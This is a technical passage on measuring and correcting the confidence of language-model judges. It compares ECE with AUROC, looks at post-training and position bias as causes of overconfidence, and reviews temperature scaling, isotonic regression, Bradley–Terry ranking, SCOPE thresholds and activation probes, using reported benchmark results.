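Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, 50 with a confidence of 0.999 and 50 with a confidence of 0.95. In the first group 45 are correct, and in the second 30 are. Mean confidence is 0.97 and accuracy is 0.75. With bins one tenth wide, all 100 verdicts land in the same bin, so the ECE is the difference, 0.22. But correct verdicts are more likely than wrong ones to have the higher confidence, and the AUROC is 0.70. Qwen2.5-14B's results on MT-Bench are close to these numbers.

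If the same judge states a confidence of 0.8 every time, its ECE is only 0.05, but its AUROC is 0.5. A stated confidence that varies for reasons unrelated to correctness would also have an AUROC of about 0.5.

The first judge's failure is easier to repair. Replacing 0.999 with 0.90 and 0.95 with 0.60 would bring its ECE to 0 and leave its AUROC at 0.70, whereas no rescaling can turn a constant 0.8 into a ranking. An evaluator with some labelled data is therefore usually better off starting from label probabilities. One who has no labelled data and needs a rough probability may prefer the stated number.

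### Post-training as a cause of overconfidence

The most common explanation for overconfidence is post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report plotted the model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions against its accuracy, and the two matched closely before post-training but much less well afterwards. Puech and colleagues cite OpenAI on this point as their reason for sampling GPT-6 Luna's choices instead of reading its token probabilities.

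There is a plausible mechanism. Pre-training teaches a model to match frequencies. If A is the right continuation 70% of the time, the training loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has a different optimum. If A is correct with probability 0.7 and the model chooses it with probability $q$, the expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

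which is highest at $q = 1$. The model does best by always choosing A, even though it will be wrong 30% of the time. After such training, its sampling rate no longer reflects its chance of being right. Li and colleagues make a related argument about judges trained on single preference labels, where the training objective favours the most common answer and discards the rest.

Newer results are consistent with this account but don't test it properly. In the exam experiments by Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of only 0.005, while Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had an ECE of 0.049 under the same conditions. The 8B model's name lacks the "Instruct" suffix, which suggests it is the pre-trained version. A softmax over label logits evidently need not be overconfident. But the two models differ in size as well as training, and neither was judging responses.

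Hu compares two models from the same family on the moderation task. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.368, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made from it by training on reasoning texts, had an ECE of 0.109. Most of this improvement probably came from better verdicts rather than lower confidence, because accuracy rose from 53.6% to 81.5% while the upper limit on mean confidence (accuracy plus ECE) went from 0.904 to 0.924. The distilled model also reasoned before each decision, so this comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning.

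A proper test would run the same judge prompt on the same pairs before and after a model's post-training, but none of these studies did that.

### Format commitment

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* offers another explanation. It argues that token probabilities show the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer format, and that asking for an explicit probability forces the model to assess its uncertainty.

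The paper asserts this but doesn't test it. Its comparison changed both the question and the format, so it can't separate their effects. The published prompt adds to the doubt because it doesn't match the explanation, which describes a judge told to output just "A" or "B". The prompt allows a tie and asks for the verdict on a line that starts with "CHOICE:", followed by a confidence rating.

The exam results for Llama 3.1 8B also count against the strong claim that a one-letter format always causes overconfidence, because that model answered with single letters and its probabilities were well calibrated. The format might still cause overconfidence in models that have gone through post-training. One could test this by asking the same question and varying only the form of the reply, for example by comparing a bare letter with a full sentence that ends in the letter.

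### Position bias

Of the three causes, researchers have tested only position bias on pairwise judges. A judge that strongly favors the response in one position is confident even when that response is worse, so averaging the probabilities from both response orders should reduce the overconfidence.

In Badshah and colleagues' 12 main combinations, Bidirectional Preference Entropy, which averages the judge's probabilities over both answer orders, lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 13% to 50%. Answer position probably accounts for less of the error than these reductions suggest, because averaging also raised accuracy, and it lowers confidence when the two orders disagree, whatever the cause.

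Li and colleagues measured how much order matters for individual pairs by comparing the probabilities a judge gave the same response when it appeared first and second. The average difference was 0.19 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B. If the target doesn't depend on order, the errors of the two probabilities must average at least half the difference between them, so order alone causes an average error of at least 17 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B.

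When a judge favors one option, its overconfidence can also be concentrated in one kind of verdict. In Hu's moderation test, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on benign ones, because it flagged nearly everything with high confidence. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, it flagged 97% of the harmless prompts. When Hu swapped the letters for flagging and not flagging, that fell to 33%. Much of the over-flagging therefore came from a preference for an option's letter or place in the list. Hu doesn't report the ECE after the swap, so it is unclear how much of the overconfidence the swap removed.

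Much of the overconfidence comes from something other than answer position. On JudgeBench, averaging over both answer orders still left Qwen2.5-14B with an ECE of 0.232, down from 0.367, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 60.4%.

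## Correcting the probabilities with labelled data

An evaluator who knows the right verdict for a few hundred pairs can measure how overconfident a judge is and correct for it. The simplest correction changes only how extreme the probabilities are, while others can also change which response wins. All assume that the labelled pairs resemble the pairs the judge will compare later.

### Dividing the log-odds by one number

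Temperature scaling uses the softmax temperature formula from earlier to compute a corrected probability of A, $p'_A$. It divides every pair's log-odds $L = z_A - z_B$ by the same constant $\tau$. For example, log-odds of 4 give an uncorrected probability of 0.98. With $\tau = 4$, the log-odds shrink to 1 and $p'_A$ is 0.73.

To choose $\tau$, the evaluator takes $N$ labelled pairs, sets $y_i = 1$ if the reference choice is A and $y_i = 0$ if it is B, and finds the $\tau$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood:

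$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln p'_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p'_i)\bigr]$$

Wrong verdicts add more to the sum when the judge is more confident. A wrong verdict with a confidence of 0.999 adds 6.9, and one at 0.73 adds 1.3. An overconfident judge makes many high-confidence mistakes, so its best $\tau$ is above 1.

In the previous section's example, a judge gave 50 verdicts at 0.999 confidence (90% correct) and 50 at 0.95 (60% correct). The best single temperature for this judge is about 3.75, which changes the two confidences to 0.86 and 0.69 and cuts the ECE from 0.22 to 0.06. Matching both accuracies would take a temperature of 3.1 for the first group and 7.3 for the second.

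With two labels, applying a temperature never changes the winner or the ranking of pairs by confidence, so accuracy and AUROC stay the same. With a third label for ties, the winner still stays the same, but the ranking can change. Suppose one pair has probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, and another has 0.51, 0.489 and 0.001. At a temperature of 4, their top probabilities become 0.38 and 0.45, so the second pair now ranks higher.

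An evaluator who runs both answer orders can keep the ranking of pairs unchanged by averaging each pair's two probabilities before rescaling. Suppose one pair has log-odds of 8 and −2 in the two orders, and another has 0.5 and 0.3. Their mean probabilities are 0.56 and 0.60. Dividing all four log-odds by 4 before averaging the probabilities gives means of 0.63 and 0.52, which reverses the ranking.

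### Intercepts and isotonic regression

Logistic fitting, also called Platt scaling, adds an intercept $c$ to the slope $a$:

$$p'_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aL + c)}}$$

With $c = 0$, this is temperature scaling with $\tau = 1/a$. The intercept shifts all the log-odds in the same direction, much as subtracting an estimated lean does, so it can change which answer wins.

An intercept can also change how pairs rank by confidence. If one pair has log-odds of 2 and another has −1.5, the confidence is 0.88 in A for the first and 0.82 in B for the second. With $c = -1$, the log-odds become 1 and −2.5, so the confidences become 0.73 and 0.92, and the second pair now ranks higher. An evaluator who has already averaged over both answer orders has little need for an intercept, because the average doesn't depend on which response the prompt called A.

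One can instead fit the slope and intercept to the confidence in the winner. In the example with two groups of verdicts, a slope of 0.45 and an intercept of −0.93 give exactly 0.90 and 0.60. But the same curve maps any raw confidence below about 0.89 to less than 0.5, which implies that the losing response is more likely to be the better one. The labelled data contained no verdicts in that range, so this extrapolation is a poor reason to reverse them.

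Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected probability never falls as the raw one rises, so the curve need not be S-shaped. Suppose six labelled verdicts, sorted from least to most confident, are wrong, right, wrong, right, right and right. The method scores wrong verdicts 0 and right ones 1, giving 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, then averages neighbours wherever the sequence falls. The second and third values both become 0.5, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1. The three most confident verdicts get a probability of 1 based on only three cases, which shows how easily the method overfits a small sample.

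The table compares the corrections when the evaluator fits each one to the log-odds for A in a two-label judge.

| Correction | Numbers to fit | Can change the winner | Can change the ranking by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | No | No |
| Slope and intercept | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | Up to one per labelled pair | Yes | Yes |

### How well one temperature works

In the content moderation test from the previous section, Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the roughly 1,400 texts and measured ECE on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 random splits.

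| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

The ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. These corrections are large, since a temperature of 8.1 turns a confidence of 0.97 into 0.61.

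Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 0.118 after temperature scaling. It flagged 85% of the harmless texts, so most of its errors were false positives, and a temperature can't correct a bias toward one label. An intercept might have helped, but Hu fitted only temperatures.

Temperature scaling also did not help find the errors. If a person reviewed the less confident half of the texts, the error rate on the other half would be 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, down from 13.6% overall, and 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B, down from 32.2%, with or without scaling. OLMo-2-7B needed the mildest correction of the six models but would benefit least from review.

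A single temperature for several kinds of data can also hide large differences in calibration between them. Before scaling, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.446 on one of the seven benchmarks and 0.039 on another, and no single temperature suits both.

Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, reports a similar improvement for a different kind of confidence. The judge, CLM-v0.1-8B, chooses between candidate answers by the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent texts) instead of writing a label, and it gives each candidate a probability. The results are therefore evidence about temperature scaling in general, not about label logits.

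A single temperature, fitted on 30% of the data, lowered the ECE on six benchmarks from 0.235–0.402 to 0.032–0.062. The temperature was 20.1, the highest value the search allowed, so the best value may be higher. It turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.56, which was about right for this judge because it was correct only 47.5% to 59.3% of the time on the pairwise benchmarks.

The judge wasn't useful despite its low ECE. Nandakishore tried sending only the judge's low-confidence verdicts to a larger model, but had to send 92% to 100% of all verdicts to keep at least 97% of the larger model's accuracy.

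Nandakishore also fitted a separate isotonic curve for each benchmark. This gave a lower ECE than the shared temperature on five of the six benchmarks, but on JudgeBench the ECE was 0.122, compared with 0.062 for the shared temperature. JudgeBench has only 620 pairs, so the curve was probably fitted on fewer than 200 of them. With a few hundred labelled pairs, fitting a temperature is safer than fitting an isotonic curve.

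### Corrections that depend on the pair

The corrections so far give the same probability to any two verdicts with the same log-odds. But a judge that favours long answers is more overconfident when it picks the longer response than when it picks the shorter one. An evaluator can allow for this by adding a length-difference term to the logistic formula.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this with multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be calibrated within many groups of pairs, such as pairs in which the first response is longer or one response comes from the judge's own model family. The algorithm uses embeddings of the two responses to find groups where the confidence is wrong, and corrects it there. In all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, it had less error within groups than corrections that treat all pairs alike.

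These corrections can change verdicts, and they raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average across five datasets. Part of that gain may come from learning directly what people prefer rather than from correcting bias, because the algorithm uses embeddings of both responses and up to tens of thousands of human choices. On MT-Bench, the smallest dataset (709 pairs), it only matched the accuracy of the best alternative. The experiments also started from the judge's stated confidence, so the size of the gain for label probabilities is unknown.

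### How overconfidence distorts a ranking

Evaluators who rank many systems often fit one score per system to all the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model gives system $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

so the difference between two scores is the log-odds that one system beats the other. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, compare two ways to fit it. Hard fitting counts each comparison as a win or a loss. Soft fitting uses the judge's probabilities $p_{ij}$, and finds scores for which each system's predicted probabilities of winning add up to the same total as its observed ones.

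If the judge's log-odds are consistent with the model, dividing them all by a temperature divides all the scores by it too, so the ranking stays the same. If the log-odds are inconsistent, the ranking can change. For example, if a judge gives X log-odds of 1 over Y and 3 over Z, the model implies that Y has log-odds of 2 over Z, so a judge that gives 8 is inconsistent.

| | Raw probability | With a temperature of 4 |
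|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| X beats Z | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Y beats Z | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Average for X | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Average for Y | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Average for Z | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The raw probabilities rank X first and the corrected ones rank Y first, although the correction doesn't change the winner of any comparison. In the raw ranking, Y's very strong win over Z counts for hardly more than X's weaker win, because both have raw probabilities close to 1.

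Qian and colleagues tested eight open judges of 3 to 9 billion parameters on SummEval, which has 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 articles. They measured the rank correlation between the judges' results and human scores. For several judges, using only the win or loss (hard fitting) gave a better ranking than using the probability (soft fitting). Qwen2.5-7B's correlation was 0.446 with hard fitting and 0.424 with soft fitting. The judges also produced cycles that no set of scores can fit, such as preferring one summary to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

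### Giving each judge its own reliability

When several judges compare the same texts, soft fitting amounts to averaging their probabilities, which gives an erratic judge the same weight as a consistent one. Qian and colleagues instead give judge $k$ a parameter of its own, written here as $\tau_k$ because it acts like a temperature:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)/\tau_k}}$$

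The fit estimates the scores and all the $\tau_k$ together, without human labels. If a judge's probabilities contradict one another, no large score differences can match them, so the best fit gives that judge a large $\tau_k$. Its comparisons then count for less, because the fit weights each judge's deviations by $1/\tau_k$. With only one judge, $\tau_k$ has no effect on the ranking, because rescaling the scores cancels it.

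The table shows average rank correlations with human scores on SummEval and on Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue replies.

| Method, all eight judges | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Hard Bradley–Terry | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Soft Bradley–Terry | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| Soft, with temperatures fitted to human scores | 0.502 | 0.584 |
| Soft, with a reliability parameter per judge | 0.505 | 0.598 |

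Temperatures that improve calibration don't necessarily improve a ranking. Even though the fourth method fitted its temperatures on the test data, it did no better than uncorrected soft fitting on Topical-Chat.

Answer order probably explains the improvement over the plain average better than the Bradley–Terry model, which Qian and colleagues credit. They averaged each pair's probabilities over both answer orders before fitting the model, but apparently not before taking the plain average. When every text is compared with every other, as here, soft fitting ranks the texts exactly as their average order-corrected probabilities do, so with soft fitting the model can't have improved the ranking.

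The reliability parameters help mainly when nobody knows which judge is best. Gemma-2-9B alone scored 0.504 on SummEval with soft fitting, almost the same as all eight judges together with reliability parameters. The parameters measure consistency and sharpness, not accuracy, so the method can't detect the bias if most judges consistently prefer longer answers, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge.

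### Accepting only some verdicts

An evaluator who only needs a set of verdicts with few errors can do without accurate probabilities and leave the remaining pairs to people. Badshah and colleagues designed SCOPE for this purpose. The user chooses a target error rate $\alpha$, and SCOPE uses labelled pairs to find a threshold on Bidirectional Preference Entropy, an uncertainty score computed from both answer orders.

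For each possible threshold, SCOPE counts the labelled verdicts it would accept and the errors among them. The threshold passes if

$$\text{errors} - \alpha \times \text{accepted} \le -1$$

With a target error rate of 10%, 200 accepted verdicts can include at most 19 errors, one fewer than 10% of 200. A threshold that accepts ten verdicts passes only if all ten are correct, and one that accepts fewer than ten never passes. SCOPE picks the passing threshold that accepts the most verdicts. If no threshold passes, it accepts none.

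A threshold can fail even though a looser one passes. If the 30 most confident verdicts are correct, the left side is −3 and the threshold passes. If the next five are wrong, the left side rises to 1.5 and the threshold that includes them fails. If the 30 after those are correct, it falls to −1.5 and the looser threshold passes.

The −1 allows for one new verdict. Each pair has a loss of 0 if SCOPE rejects the verdict, −0.1 if it accepts a correct one and 0.9 if it accepts a wrong one. The rule keeps the total over the labelled pairs at −1 or below, so adding a new pair brings it to at most −0.1. Badshah and colleagues argue that if the labelled pairs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, the new pair's expected loss equals the average over all the pairs, which is negative. A negative expected loss means that fewer than 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong.

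The step from exchangeability to the average doesn't hold, because SCOPE chooses the threshold using the labelled pairs but not the new one. For example, if a judge is wrong 20% of the time regardless of its confidence, its ten most confident verdicts will all be correct by luck in about 11% of labelled sets. SCOPE then finds a passing threshold, but 20% of the new verdicts it accepts are wrong, so exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee the 10% limit. The problem should be small when there are many labelled pairs and the confidence score ranks errors well.

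In the experiments, the average error rate did stay below the target. Badshah and colleagues split each benchmark in half, chose the threshold on one half and tested it on the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. With a 10% target, the average error on the three main benchmarks was between 9.7% and 9.9%. The share of verdicts that SCOPE accepted varied much more:

| Judge | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | PKU-SafeRLHF | JudgeBench |
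|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.4% | 43.0% | 24.6% | 13.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.2% | 46.6% | 50.4% | 20.0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.3% | 55.1% | 50.2% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.5% | 58.3% | 54.3% | – | – |

With Qwen2.5-7B on JudgeBench, people would still have to judge almost 98% of the pairs. On MT-Bench, raising the target from 5% to 20% increases the share of verdicts the same judge keeps from 1.8% to 80.2%.

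An evaluator has only one labelled set, and the error on that set may differ from the average. For Skywork-Critic on MT-Bench, the mean error was 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so the error probably exceeded 10% on a large share of the individual splits. Someone who needs more assurance can set a lower target or use a stricter method. Trust-or-Escalate, which uses conservative statistical bounds, accepted 17% to 23% of MT-Bench verdicts at the same target. It also used a coarser confidence score, so the stricter bounds don't fully explain the difference from SCOPE.

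SCOPE reached most of its coverage with about 200 labelled pairs, but the labels have to be accurate. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, Qwen2.5-7B's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 24.8% to 5.9%. Flipped labels make correct verdicts look like errors, so SCOPE tightens the threshold. Real disagreement between annotators should have a similar effect.

### When the new pairs are different

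Thresholds set on labelled pairs from one source can fail badly on pairs from another. Badshah and colleagues used RewardBench to set thresholds for a 10% error rate, then applied them to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Across the four judges, between 14.9% and 20.3% of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

The judges are right more often on RewardBench, so SCOPE can choose a loose threshold there. For Qwen2.5-32B, the threshold chosen on RewardBench accepted 98% of verdicts on both RewardBench and MT-Bench, although the judge is wrong on about 22% of MT-Bench pairs. Thresholds chosen on MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena gave error rates of only 3.5% to 6.7% on RewardBench, but rejected many verdicts that SCOPE could have accepted.

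Even similar benchmarks aren't fully interchangeable. Thresholds from Chatbot Arena gave error rates of 10.3% to 12.2% on MT-Bench for three of the four judges, although Badshah and colleagues describe transfer between these two as successful. A temperature that suits easy pairs will likewise leave the judge overconfident on hard ones. The best protection is to label a random sample of the pairs the judge will compare.

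### Reading the judge's internal activations

A temperature can't improve the ranking of verdicts, but other information from the model might. A language model computes lists of numbers called activations while processing a prompt, and the label logits are only a small summary of them. A probe is a small model trained to predict from the activations whether a verdict or answer is correct.

Gulati and Wunder compared a probe with the label probability on the same prompts. Three open models solved maths problems and then judged their own answers with yes or no. The probe read 32 of each model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the text. The table gives AUROC and the share of wrong answers caught when a person reviews the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. The sixth column is for a probe trained on the other dataset.

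| Model | Dataset | AUROC, label | AUROC, probe | Caught, label → probe | AUROC, transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26.3% → 48.7% | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 30.8% → 40.2% | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12.0% → 22.7% | 0.757 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20.0% → 25.4% | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 15.7% → 17.0% | 0.763 |
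| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8.0% → 10.1% | 0.595 |

For Gemma 3 on GSM8K, reviewing 66 of the 1,319 answers would catch about 39 of the 80 errors if the probe chose which answers to review, and 21 if the label probability did. Almost half of Llama 3.1's answers on MATH were wrong, so reviewing 5% of them could catch at most 10.1% of the errors. The probe's gain there looks small because of this limit, even though nearly every answer it selected was wrong.

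The results for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K show why AUROC isn't enough to choose between the two scores. The label probability had a slightly higher AUROC, possibly by chance, but the probe caught more errors when only the lowest-ranked 5% of answers were reviewed. AUROC also depends on how the other 95% are ranked.

The probe's advantage mostly disappeared on the other dataset, where the label probability had the higher AUROC in five of six cases. The two datasets also differed in numerical precision and maximum answer length, so the change in maths problems may not be the only cause. Gulati and Wunder recommend falling back on the label probability when there is no labelled data from the new setting.

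The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from thousands of labelled answers while the label probability used none. Some of what the probe learned may be simple. A detector trained on GSM8K with only seven surface features, such as answer length, still reached an AUROC of 0.771 on MATH for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.696 for the label probability.

Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes for pairwise judges that reason before their verdict, whose label probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1. Each probe uses the activations at the last token to predict the probability that the verdict is correct. On JudgeBench, the probes had a higher AUROC than the maximum token probability for all seven judges, by 4 to 20 points on a scale of 100. As noted earlier, the maximum token probability may not be the probability of the verdict token. The confidence that judges stated in words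 came much closer to the probes' AUROC, and exceeded it for one judge.

The probes' calibration depended on the benchmark's difficulty, as it did with SCOPE. The probes were trained on a separate set of about 23,000 labelled pairs. For the six judges that weren't mixture-of-experts models, the probes' ECE on JudgeBench was 0.048 to 0.135, compared with 0.107 to 0.263 for stated confidence. On the easier RewardBench, the probes were underconfident and did worse than stated confidence for all six judges, by a wide margin for five and slightly for the sixth.

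A probe needs the judge's activations, so it can be used on open-weight models or by companies that run their own models, but not through an ordinary API. It may also need retraining whenever the judge changes. Temperature scaling needs only the two label log-probabilities, and refitting it for a new judge means running that judge on the same labelled pairs and fitting one number, the temperature.
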